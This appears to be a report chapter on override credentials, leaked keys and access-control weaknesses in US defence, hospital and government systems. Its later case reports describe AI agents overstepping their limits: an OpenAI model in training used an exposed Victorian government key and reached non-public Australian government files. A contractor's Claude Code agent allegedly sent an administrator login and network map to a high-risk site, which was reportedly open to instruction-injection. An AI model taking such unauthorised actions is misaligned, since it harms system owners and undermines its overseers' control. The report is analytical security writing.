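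The auditors blamed the weaknesses on a lack of checking. The services had not set up a way to monitor whether their security measures worked, and the agencies that hired the contractors had not verified, before or after signing the contracts, that the contractors met the NIST standard. The auditors made 34 recommendations across the whole report, which also covered how the department managed AI. At publication, they had closed three and were in dispute over eight. Officials had agreed to act on the other 23 but had not yet proved that they had done so.

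In October 2025, more than five years later, DoD OIG still listed three recommendations as open. They call for strong passwords and a second login factor, regular monitoring for unusual activity, and secure server rooms, racks and keys. All three were probably addressed to the Marine Corps. The auditors addressed each recommendation separately to the four services, and the open ones have reference numbers ending in 2, which matches the Marine Corps's place on the list. The same three were also the only ones in this group that the Marine Corps had not yet completed in 2020.

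An open recommendation means that the auditors haven't received enough evidence that the weakness is gone, so it may already have been fixed. The Marine Corps told them in 2020 that the project's laptops now required strong passwords, but the auditors kept the recommendation open until its chief information officer could show that she had verified this. Similarly, the key may have been in its safe since 2020 without anyone sending the auditors the paperwork.

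### Administrators nobody properly approved

Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, collects data from 437 of the department's financial and other systems so that officials can analyse it together. Its administrators work under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's main AI office. Advana is best classed as a system holding data that AI may use, because the published findings concern accounts and data transfers, not AI models.

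A recent Inspector General audit of the platform, summarised by the trade publication MeriTalk, found that 26 of 29 users with privileged access had received it without an accurate and complete request form. The office that granted the access had no effective process for monitoring who used the platform. It had also connected 78 of 387 source systems without first agreeing on how to share the data.

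The 26 users with missing forms may all have needed their access, but the form should record who asked for it, for what purpose and who approved it. Without it, if one of them moves to another job, a manager has no record to check when deciding whether to close the account. This is how the supplier's engineer at the fictional benefits agency left behind a powerful account with no owner. At Advana, the lack of monitoring would also make such an account harder to notice.

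Someone who stole one of these privileged logins might be able to read data from many parts of the department at once, depending on the login's permissions. Wrong data would be a subtler problem. The auditors found that the office did not check that the platform received accurate and complete data, and warned that bad data could mislead the department's leaders. They were mainly concerned with errors in transfer, but the lack of checks would also help an intruder who changed records on purpose. An AI model that used those records would give a wrong answer even if the model itself worked correctly.

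Officials said they hadn't believed the NIST requirements applied to every source system, and they also cited staff shortages and high turnover. They accepted two of the auditors' 12 recommendations and rejected ten, including one to sign the 78 missing agreements immediately. They planned to use fewer such agreements and keep them for unusual cases. Some of this is a legitimate disagreement about paperwork, since 387 separate agreements are a lot to maintain, but there seems to be no similar reason for the office not to know who approved its administrators.

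### A prototype where every login opened everything

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield network. It connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders, and carries AI models. In 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Microsoft and the data analysis company Palantir. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

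On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo. Reuters saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg published its report as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of their clearance or whether they needed them for their work. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran applications from other companies that the Army hadn't checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that still needed to be assessed.

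Users of the prototype still had to log in, so their accounts weren't override credentials in the strict sense. Authentication worked, but the system had almost no authorisation controls. A soldier who logged in to find out where to deliver fuel might also have been able to open intelligence reports that only a few officers should see. A thief could have read as much data with her password as with an administrator's. The memo as reported doesn't show that she could also create accounts or change permissions, as an administrator could.

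The number of such logins makes this worse than an ordinary emergency account. If each of N people can open everything, and a thief has a probability c of stealing any one person's login in a year, the chance that he gets at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - c)^{N}$$

With c = 1%, the chance that at least one login is stolen is 4.9% for five administrators and 99.3% for 500 ordinary users. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that thefts are independent. If the 500 users' access were properly limited, a theft would be just as likely, but the thief would get only what one user could see.

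If an agency follows Microsoft's advice, it keeps the credential for an emergency account in a safe and sets an alarm to go off at every use. These safeguards are impractical for 500 everyday passwords, because people need them constantly and the alarm would go off all day. The missing log also makes it impossible to review access afterwards. If the Army had learned that somebody had leaked a secret document, it couldn't have used the system's records to find out whose login had opened it. It might then have had to cancel every login, perhaps in the middle of a battle, to be sure of cutting off whoever leaked the document.

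The prototype, as Chiulli described it, gave everyone broad access and kept no record of its use. Broad access can be useful on a battlefield. If a commander is killed, his replacement may need his maps immediately, and people could die if the system refuses her. But an audited override would let her open the maps and still record that she did.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort out and reduce security weaknesses. These statements are all compatible with the memo, since Anduril was describing a later date, Palantir was describing only its own product, and Garciga was treating the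 findings as useful. None of the three, as reported, denied that every user could reach everything on 5 September. The system was an early prototype, and security reviews are meant to find such faults before soldiers depend on a system.

The programme has grown since then. On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer for NGC2, with Palantir as a partner. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) described this as the move from prototype to delivery, and reported that an infantry division had used the system in May in an exercise with simulated cyber attacks. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reported that the decision falls under a ten-year contract, worth up to $20 billion, that the Army had awarded to Anduril in March. A second division, where Lockheed Martin leads the work, will use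 the same data layer.

The Army presumably wouldn't have expanded the system if every user could still open every file. But its announcement doesn't mention access limits or logging, or give the results of the simulated attacks. Anduril's 2025 statement is still the main public evidence that the Army and its suppliers have fixed the faults.

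## Access logs, code scans and surveys: how often overrides are used and exposed

Finding an exposed override credential shows that somebody was careless, but not how often people use it or how many copies exist. Researchers have counted emergency overrides mainly in hospitals. Povey thought hospitals would suit optimistic security, which allows access first and checks it afterwards. In the Norwegian and Portuguese hospitals described here, staff used the override so often that it became part of ordinary work. Both studies concern patient records, not AI systems.

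### Half the patients in the log

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from hospitals in central Norway. Each employee had basic permissions and could extend them temporarily to open another patient's record, which left a log entry for an administrator to review. Staff used this exception to open the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, about 45% of users had used it. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the mechanism too often for it to be considered an exception, and that the log was too large to audit for misuse.

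The staff had a good excuse, because a hospital can't easily predict who will need which record. A doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that clinicians need a way around strict rules because care often takes unexpected turns. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of doctors in training, who change departments every 30 days. If their permissions cover only one department, somebody has to reset them after each move, and the doctors can no longer open a former patient's record when a colleague asks about that patient.

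A doctor wrongly denied access to a record could ask the IT office for permission and wait, or use the override and have the record in seconds. Once she has used the override a few times without trouble, it becomes her usual way of opening records, and she will probably show the next trainee. The override also hides the permissions mistake, because doctors who can get around it have no reason to complain and get it corrected.

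The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14* tells health organisations to have staff justify every emergency access they grant themselves, and to follow up each one as a departure from the rules. At the hospitals Rostad and Edsberg studied, even one entry per patient would make about 53,700 entries. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

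### Genetic reports in Porto

A hospital in Porto, Portugal, tried a much narrower override with a sterner warning. Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to see patients' genetic information, so the hospital listed the authorised staff. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a window that explained the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to proceed. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, compared the logs from before and after the change.

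| | Nov 2007 to Apr 2009 | May 2009 to Dec 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Times authorised staff opened a report | 159 | 567 |
| Times other staff opened a report | 842 | 3,071 |
| Times other staff gave up at the warning | no warning yet | 2,537 |
| Other staff's share of all openings | 84% | 84% |

The warning had some effect, since unauthorised staff gave up in 45% of their attempts. But their share of the reports opened didn't change. They also opened more reports each month than before (about 70, up from 47), although the number of genetic reports in the system had nearly tripled.

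It is also unclear why people gave up. In 93% of those 2,537 attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline to see the report. Ferreira and colleagues wondered whether some users mistook the warning for a fault and meant to restart. If so, a doctor who tried again and went ahead could appear in the log under both outcomes.

The reasons users gave suggest that the hospital's list of authorised users was too short. In 27% of the overrides, users chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group". In another 17%, they typed that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. A doctor who orders a test would normally expect to read the result. The most common choice, at 40%, was that the matter was urgent, which could cover many different situations.

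Frequent users tended to give the same reason every time. One person overrode the rule 131 times in four years and always claimed to belong to the authorised group. Another typed 124 times that they had asked for the exam. Both may have been telling the truth, and perhaps the hospital should have added them to the list in the first month. But a nosy employee who gave the same reasons would leave identical log entries.

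Other hospitals have first tried to fit access rules to the way staff work. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues described rules at the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires that were based on a qualitative study. Users who fell outside the rules had to enter a justification in a pop-up window.

### Ten bad entries among thousands

Routine use makes abuse hard to find even for a diligent reviewer. Suppose the fictional benefits agency lets caseworkers override its regional limits, and they do so 3,000 times a year. Ten of these overrides are abusive, such as a caseworker looking up her former husband. A program flags suspicious entries. It catches 80% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The share of flagged entries that are really abusive is then

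$$\frac{0.8 \times 10}{0.8 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 2990} \approx 5\%$$

The reviewer has to question about 19 innocent caseworkers for each guilty one, and will probably stop taking the flags seriously.

Now suppose the agency finds that most overrides come from caseworkers covering for colleagues in the next region, and gives them ordinary permission to do so. The overrides fall to 300. If the same ten are still among them, about 36% of the flags are correct, although the program hasn't improved. But a caseworker who abuses the new permission won't trigger an override, so the agency would still need to log ordinary access.

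### Passwords taped to the machine

Logs record only the overrides that go through the official route. To find the others, Koppel and colleagues interviewed and watched hundreds of medical workers, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT staff and managers. They found whole hospital units sharing one password for a medical device and taping it to the device. Locked emergency supply rooms had the code written on the door, because nobody wanted a colleague stuck outside during an emergency. One supplier handed out stickers so that users could write down their username and password and put them on the monitor.

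Most of this saved people time. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in, which would be about 90 logins. At another hospital, the most junior team member had the job of pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the computers from locking.

Shared credentials also caused harm. A hospital technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake patient reports, which the system would have recorded as the doctor's. Stricter rules can make sharing worse. A medical informatics officer complained that regular password expiry "forces everyone to write down their password."

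Defence workers have also found ways around password expiry. Penn Current's *When good computer users do bad things* (2014) described an earlier interview study that Koppel and others carried out for the Army Research Office. Employees who had to change their passwords every 90 days phoned the help desk, said they had forgotten their password, and went on using the old one. The help desk's power to reset passwords is a kind of override, and these employees used it to get around the expiry rule without stealing anything.

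These interviews explain why people work around the rules but don't measure how many do. Koppel and colleagues wrote that workarounds were the norm, but researchers looking for workarounds tend to collect the striking ones. Most of the people Koppel's team studied were clinicians, not server administrators.

Programmers are closer to that group. *Pushed by Accident* surveyed 109 developers about the passwords and keys in their code, and 33 of them (30.3%) had encountered a leak. Even if the sample were random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 22% to 39%.

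### Keys in public code

Leaked keys are easier to count than shared passwords because anybody can search published code for them. Many programs send an API key, a string that identifies the account they are using, with each request to an outside service. Programmers often write the key into the code, which makes it a hard-coded credential, and then publish the code by mistake.

In *How Bad Can It Git* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves carried out the first large study of exposed keys on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They searched newly published files for almost six months from October 2017, as well as a snapshot of older projects. They looked for keys with a recognisable format, such as Amazon's, which begin with AKIA. After filtering out obvious example keys and nonsense strings, they had 201,642 different keys from more than 100,000 projects.

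The researchers inspected a sample of 240 keys by hand and estimated that 89% of the full set were sensitive. They never tried the keys, because doing so might have cost the owners money or exposed private data. A person can tell a real key from a test key by reading the surrounding code, but the code doesn't show whether the owner has already cancelled the key.

Most programmers who removed a key did so quickly. About 6% of the keys were gone within an hour and 12% within a day, but 81% were still there after 16 days. Even a quick removal may have been too late, since a newly published file typically appeared in GitHub's search results within 20 seconds. GitHub also keeps old versions of files, and none of the programmers who deleted a key but kept the project had erased the key from the project's history, so anyone could still look it up.

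Meli and colleagues left out ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a later team used neural networks to detect 142,479 such passwords in 64,045 GitHub projects.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched websites instead of code projects and tested the keys they found. They scanned the front pages of about ten million popular sites as a browser loaded them in September 2025, then sent each suspected key to the service it belonged to in a harmless request, such as asking which account the key was for. Of about two million candidates, 1,748 worked.

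| Service | Suspected keys | Working keys | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | under 0.1% |
| Amazon Web Services | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 18% |
| Stripe (payments) | 654 | 277 | 42% |

Most of the false alarms came from GitHub's old key format, which looks like many other random strings on a web page. The rejected OpenAI keys were properly formed, but their owners had apparently cancelled or replaced them before the test. Even a careful count of recognisable keys can therefore be several times the number that work. But 1,748 is certainly too low as a total for the web, because the researchers tested keys for only 14 services and looked only at front pages.

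The researchers checked older copies of the pages and found that the working keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years. A scan on a single day is much more likely to catch a key that stays up for a year than one removed after an hour, so the average for all leaked keys is probably shorter. But the keys in the sample were still exposed at the time of the scan, so their average total exposure will be longer than 12 months.

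Owners who received a warning often deleted the exposed key from the page without revoking it. Within two weeks of Demir and colleagues emailing the affected organisations, the number of keys visible on the pages fell from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell only from 1,175 to 865. A thief may already have a copy of a deleted key or find one in a web archive. Almost six months after the warning, 660 keys still worked.

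Some owners didn't know what their keys could do. A developer who wrote the firmware for a radio transmitter that manufacturers use in drones and toys first told the researchers that his exposed GitHub key could only read public code. When he checked, he found that it gave full control. A thief with all 119 working GitHub keys could have changed 9,720 projects, 3,496 of them with a single key. The scan also found working credentials for a state's school-safety platform and for a police and court records system.

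The largest figures come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials. It reported almost 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in code that programmers published on GitHub in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. It found at least one secret in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public projects it scanned. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the total depends on what the company counts as a secret and how it treats duplicates, so it isn't a census. Detecting a key also doesn't show that it worked.

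*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a report that leaks of OpenAI keys had grown 1,212-fold, to an average of 46,000 a month. This claim deserves even more caution, because almost nobody had an OpenAI key a few years earlier and nearly any later number would show a huge increase. Demir and colleagues reported a far smaller number, 181, but they had confirmed that each of those keys worked.

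AI agents may leak keys in places these scans don't cover. An agent skill is a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a new task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* explains that a skill can contain a password within an ordinary English sentence, or print one to the screen, which puts it in the model's input. Existing scanners search for keys in program code and miss both kinds of leak.

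### From hospitals to the benefits agency

The hospital figures are most relevant to overrides that many named employees can use, such as the caseworkers' regional override. If the agency draws its regions without asking how caseworkers cover for each other, it should expect override use like Porto's. Whether an AI model or a clerk wrote the summary in the file makes little difference to that use.

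These findings apply much less to an emergency account whose password is kept in a safe. The Porto hospital had 2,300 active users, each a click away from the warning window, while perhaps five people can get into the agency's safe. If somebody uses the account twice a year, the security team can investigate both logins properly. The interviews suggest a different danger, that an administrator who is tired of driving across town for the envelope may photograph the password, for the same reason that nurses tape theirs to the machine.

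The code scans apply fairly directly to an agency that rents a commercial model over the internet, because its programs need the same kind of key that Demir and colleagues found on websites. A thief with the agency's key could run up its bill, and might reach stored files if the key allows it, but couldn't copy the model's weights. Scans of public pages can't find keys on closed government networks, where the military keeps its more sensitive systems.

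None of these studies counted how often anyone uses an emergency account in a government AI system. An agency that follows Microsoft's advice to review every login should have its own figures. But one agency's figures would prove little. Suppose it uses the account 12 times in three years and finds no misuse. If p is the chance that any one use is misuse, the highest value that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

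$$(1-p)^{12} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.22$$

The agency therefore couldn't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that one use in five is misuse. If 40 agencies with the same record pooled their logs, they would have 480 uses, and the highest misuse rate they couldn't rule out would fall to about 0.6%.

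## Case reports: credentials leaked or left unprotected

The best-documented recent leak of government credentials happened at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on protecting its computers. The leaked credentials were for general government computing, not an AI system, but an agency that stores model weights in Amazon's cloud would rely on the same kind of key.

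### A public project called "Private-CISA"

On 13 November 2025, a contractor with administrator access to CISA's software development systems created a public GitHub project named "Private-CISA". KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported the leak on 18 May 2026. It identified the contractor's employer as Nightwing, a Virginia company, which declined to comment.

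One file, "importantAWStokens", contained administrator credentials for GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. Krebs wrote that the credentials gave access to three servers. Philippe Caturegli, founder of the security consultancy Seralys, tested them and found that they gave high-privilege access to three accounts, which would be more serious because one Amazon account can contain many servers, databases and storage areas.

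Another file listed usernames and plaintext passwords for dozens of internal systems, including what appears to be the secure environment where CISA develops its code. Many of the passwords were the system's name followed by the current year. An intruder already inside CISA's network might have guessed those without seeing the file.

Caturegli thought attackers would particularly want the login to CISA's store of code packages, the ready-made parts it uses to build its software. Someone who altered a package could put a back door in every program that used it, much as Karger and Schell put one in the Pentagon's copy of Multics.

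The project also contained a private key for an application connected to CISA's own GitHub organisation. Dylan Ayrey, who created a tool for finding leaked keys, told KrebsOnSecurity that the key gave full access to all the organisation's code. Anyone with the key could read private projects and change the settings that protected them. They could also attach a machine to the automated process that builds and tests software, and use it to collect more credentials.

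The administrators needed these credentials for ordinary work, but one man put copies on GitHub for his own convenience. In *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident* (July 2026), CISA said that he had copied a build and deployment project to his personal account so he could create cloud infrastructure on his own. He may also have been using GitHub to keep a work laptop and a home computer in sync. Caturegli suspected this because the man updated the project regularly and used both a work and a personal email address.

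The contractor had also turned off the GitHub feature that stops users from publishing keys. This is hard to do by accident, and some readers took it as a sign of sabotage. The project's name suggests he may instead have thought of it as private and found the warnings annoying.

The project was public for 183 days, but some credentials were there for only part of that time. Ayrey's company found that the most sensitive ones appeared in late April 2026, so they had probably been public for two or three weeks when CISA learned of them. That still gave a thief plenty of time, since Meli and colleagues found that new files on GitHub become searchable almost at once.

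GitGuardian, whose counts of leaked keys appear among the code scans, found the project during routine searches. Its researcher Guillaume Valadon at first thought the files were fake. According to KrebsOnSecurity, he later said CISA had ignored nine automated alerts. The agency may never have received them, because GitGuardian sends such alerts to the account that published the keys, which belonged to the contractor. Valadon also tried CISA's website for reporting software vulnerabilities, which handles flaws in products that other people use. On 15 May he went to Krebs, and CISA began its response when Krebs asked about the keys.

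### Why revocation took more than two days

CISA wrote that it acted "within moments" of hearing from Krebs. The project was taken off GitHub, and CISA kept a copy for investigation, shut down its development environment and cancelled the contractor's access. Caturegli found that the Amazon keys still worked for 48 hours after the project was removed. CISA didn't say how many hours it took to replace the keys, but admitted that it took longer than expected and blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to federal and industry partners.

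A leaked key takes longer to replace when several systems depend on it. Suppose the fictional benefits agency leaks the key to its storage account. The serving software uses this key to load the model weights, a backup program uses it every night, and a partner agency uses it to collect monthly statistics. If an administrator disables the key at noon, all three will fail, though perhaps not until they next need it. To avoid this, she creates a second key, installs it in each program, checks that everything works, and only then disables the first. Amazon lets a user have two working keys at once for this purpose.

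The method is safe but slow, and it assumes that she knows about all three programs. If nobody recorded the partner's monthly collection, she'll discover it when the partner complains. Even if she knows about it, she has to reach someone at the partner agency who can install the new key. CISA learned of its leak on a Friday, which probably made it harder to reach people.

CISA also had no written plan for a leak involving GitHub or cloud services, and spent part of the first days writing one. It then decided to replace every credential in every environment where the contractor had been an administrator, including those he hadn't published. This was sensible, since he could have copied those too, but it greatly increased the work.

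Some leaked credentials stayed valid much longer than the Amazon keys. On 20 May, five days after the first warning, Ayrey found that the key to CISA's GitHub organisation still worked. The agency disabled it after Krebs passed on the finding. On 22 May Krebs reported that CISA still hadn't replaced leaked credentials for other important security products, which he did not name, to avoid helping attackers.

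An agency can always revoke a key immediately and put up with whatever breaks. Whether it should depends on the usual balance between lockout and compromise. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each hour that a thief will use the leaked key. Over 48 hours the chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{48} \approx 38\%$$

If revoking a credential immediately would certainly cause an outage and replacing it carefully would avoid one, immediate revocation is better when a compromise would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as the outage. If the chance of compromise is 0.1% per hour, the total risk is 4.7%, and the compromise would have to be about 21 times as harmful as the outage. These percentages are invented, and the true hourly risk probably changes over time. A thief who watches GitHub may use a key on the first day or not at all, but a news report about the leak can attract new thieves.

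CISA took its own programmers' whole development environment offline, but it may have been less willing to cut off partners.

GitGuardian argued that an organisation that can't replace a credential quickly doesn't have operational control over it, and recommended practising the replacement before an incident. The company sells tools for this problem, but the advice is sound, and Microsoft gives similar advice about emergency accounts. By practising, an agency would also find forgotten programs that depend on a key, at a time when it can tolerate breaking them.

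### What CISA could tell from its logs

CISA examined its logs and concluded that the leak had exposed no customer or mission data. It also wrote that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments. That second claim is hard to reconcile with Caturegli's test, because he isn't part of CISA and he logged in with the keys. CISA's account doesn't make clear whether it deliberately left out a researcher's harmless check, meant only that it found no malicious use, or had no record of his login. If the logs missed his login, they are much weaker evidence that nobody else logged in.

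Ayrey thought it likely that criminals or foreign governments had noticed the keys too, since GitHub publishes a live feed of changes and his company has evidence that attackers watch it. Noticing a key isn't the same as using it, and he had no evidence of a break-in. The two views can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose that before anyone looked at the logs there was a 30% chance that an attacker had used the keys, and that the logs would reveal such use 80% of the time. If investigators find nothing, the chance that somebody used the keys falls to

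$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$$

If the logs would reveal an attack only 30% of the time, the chance is still 23%. CISA said it had the logs it needed to investigate, but it later added logging where the investigation had shown more would help.

Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to CISA on 19 May with a dozen questions about how the leak had happened. Representatives Bennie Thompson and Delia Ramirez wrote the same day, worried that it reflected a weaker security culture or poor supervision of contractors. The agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of President Trump's second term. The cuts may have slowed the response, but nobody has shown that they caused the leak, and a fully staffed agency could have hired the same contractor.

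Technical controls can prevent only some of these leaks. James Wilson, an editor at the security podcast *Risky Business*, said that organisations can stop employees from turning off GitHub's key detection. His co-host Adam Boileau noted that this doesn't cover personal accounts. CISA has since restricted uploads to public code sites by monitoring its staff's computers, which should catch a direct upload from a work laptop but won't catch someone who first moves the files to a home computer.

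### A key to xAI's models

The credential most directly connected to AI in these cases belonged to a private company. In July 2025 Krebs's site reported that an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had published a script on GitHub containing an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. GitGuardian's scanner flagged the key. Caturegli, who also examined this leak, said the key gave access to at least 52 of xAI's language models. The newest was a version of Grok 4 that xAI had created days earlier.

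The key was meant to let the employee's program send questions to the models and receive answers. Such a key doesn't normally give access to the weights, so it was considerably less powerful than "access to 52 models" may suggest. A thief could still have run up the bill and used any unreleased models among the 52 before the public did.

The employee took the script down soon after Caturegli warned him, but the key still worked when Krebs published his story. Like many of the website owners whom Demir and colleagues warned, he had deleted the key without revoking it. Revoking it should have been easy, because probably no partners depended on such a small script.

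No public evidence connects this key to government records. The leak drew attention because DOGE had given the employee who leaked it access to sensitive federal databases, and because the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million that week. His carelessness with this key is some reason to worry about how he handled other keys, but it isn't evidence that he leaked them.

### The Veterans Affairs code

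In 2022, source code from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits to former soldiers, appeared on GitHub with credentials written into it. Reports of the incident disagree about whether those credentials were administrative. The difference matters because administrative credentials could have given a thief control of a system, while ordinary or test accounts would have exposed only what their users could reach. A variable called "admin" in a published file is weak evidence of administrative access, because a programmer can give that name to an account with hardly any permissions. This leak involved general government computing, but the same question would arise for a password in an AI system's code.

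### A coding agent with an administrator's login

In the next case, someone allegedly gave a credential to an AI agent, which then sent it elsewhere. WIRED reported on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor working for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system earlier that year. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. Accenture rejects the allegations.

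The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) describes the system as a central environment that several intelligence agencies use. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified work, and holds controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts though it is not secret. According to WIRED's source, the contractor gave the agent a login so that it could write code and start cloud servers automatically. The login had administrator access and let the agent bypass the normal login controls.

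The contractor's credential was apparently legitimate, but it became an override credential when the agent received it. The agent then acted with the authority of a person the Pentagon had approved, and the system presumably recorded its work under that person's name. NIST's draft AI controls recommend a separate identity for each agent partly to avoid this. According to WIRED's sources, the Pentagon system was an environment for building software, not an AI model.

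The agent allegedly ran there for two months. The sources said it appears to have sent the contractor's login, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED didn't name the website, but reported that NIST had flagged it as high-risk. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) explains that a flaw in the site could let attackers slip instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

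The arrangement would have been risky even if the website had been safe. Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer, but the model that chooses the commands runs on remote servers, so the agent has to send those servers much of what it reads. If it opens a configuration file containing a password, that password may leave the network as part of the agent's normal work.

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It didn't say who had investigated. It also didn't say whether it was denying that the contractor had connected the agent, that the agent had sent out passwords, or only that the company had done anything wrong. The Pentagon refused to comment on its networks.

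TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of the login confirmed, while The Vanguard USA and IBTimes UK write that the agent "appears" to have sent it. All three retell WIRED's report, so TechRadar's stronger wording doesn't reflect a second investigation, and the more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

WIRED's sources said Accenture should have reported the incident to the government within 72 hours and initially didn't. Defence contracts can contain a clause that sets this deadline for certain cyber incidents, such as those affecting protected defence information. Nobody has publicly established that the clause applied here or that Accenture broke it. Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that a company would have to report an incident like the one described, but that contractors may fear losing work if they disclose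 a breach.

Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, raised a more serious possibility. Developers often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to the classified networks, so code influenced by an outsider could behave normally during the test and do harm later. Pentagon staff could therefore carry a back door onto networks that have no outside connection. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system, and no one has shown publicly that the agent's code contained anything malicious.

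According to WIRED's sources, somebody eventually identified the connection and patched the vulnerability. A patch wouldn't cancel a password that had already left the network, so if the allegations are true, the Pentagon would also have needed to replace the contractor's login and every other credential the agent could have read, as CISA did after its own leak. There is no public record of whether it did. The contractor would have had another reason to keep quiet, since the Pentagon had barred its staff from using Claude.

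### An unprotected key in Victoria

In Australia, an AI agent found a credential that a government body had left unprotected. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. It apologised for this and for how it had handled the response.

The credential was an access key to a reporting system at the state of Victoria's health information agency. 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site that drew on another outlet's summary of OpenAI's statement, reported that the agent found the key unprotected and used it to retrieve aggregate survey statistics. These give totals and averages for groups of people, so the harm seems to have been small. The government systems involved were ordinary reporting systems, and the only AI in the case was the agent that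 found the key.

It is not known how long the key had been exposed, why it existed or when the agency revoked it. Someone may even have left it visible on purpose. A web page that displays charts often has to send a key with each request for data, and anyone who inspects the page can read the key. This is harmless if the key opens only published figures, but if this one also opened unpublished figures, the mistake may have been giving it too much access.

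The Victorian case was one of several. The best known involved a portal for medical spending statistics run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent reached files there that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told the agency that this had required no private account or password. A stronger password would therefore have made no difference, so the case belongs with software flaws, not leaked credentials.

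Accounts differ on whether the agent also found credentials inside the portal. In that email, dated 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the model accessing any. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* later reported that the agent had retrieved credentials as well as internal files, and 24tv.ua also reported that it had read some credentials. OpenAI may have learned more after sending the email. Either way, Services Australia would be wise to replace any password stored in the files the agent could open, since that would be far less trouble than leaving a stolen password in use.

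As far as is known, the other incidents involved little sensitive information. The agent downloaded application settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau but didn't reach individual offenders' records. It also accessed unpublished fire statistics at the state's parks service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that its models had accessed patient records anywhere. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that the government considered the unpublished Medicare data not particularly sensitive and had since released it.

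The Australian government and OpenAI initially described events outside the Medicare portal differently. By 24 September the government had mentioned unauthorised access only at that portal, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the contacts with the other bodies, including Victoria's health department, "entirely normal". OpenAI's apology four days later referred to unauthorised access to more than one government website. The use of an exposed key may not be detectable as a break-in, which would explain why an official could see nothing unusual.

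The agent entered the Medicare portal in the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. The agency's staff didn't open the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the intrusion. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion.

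### Who finds a leak, and which leaks nobody finds

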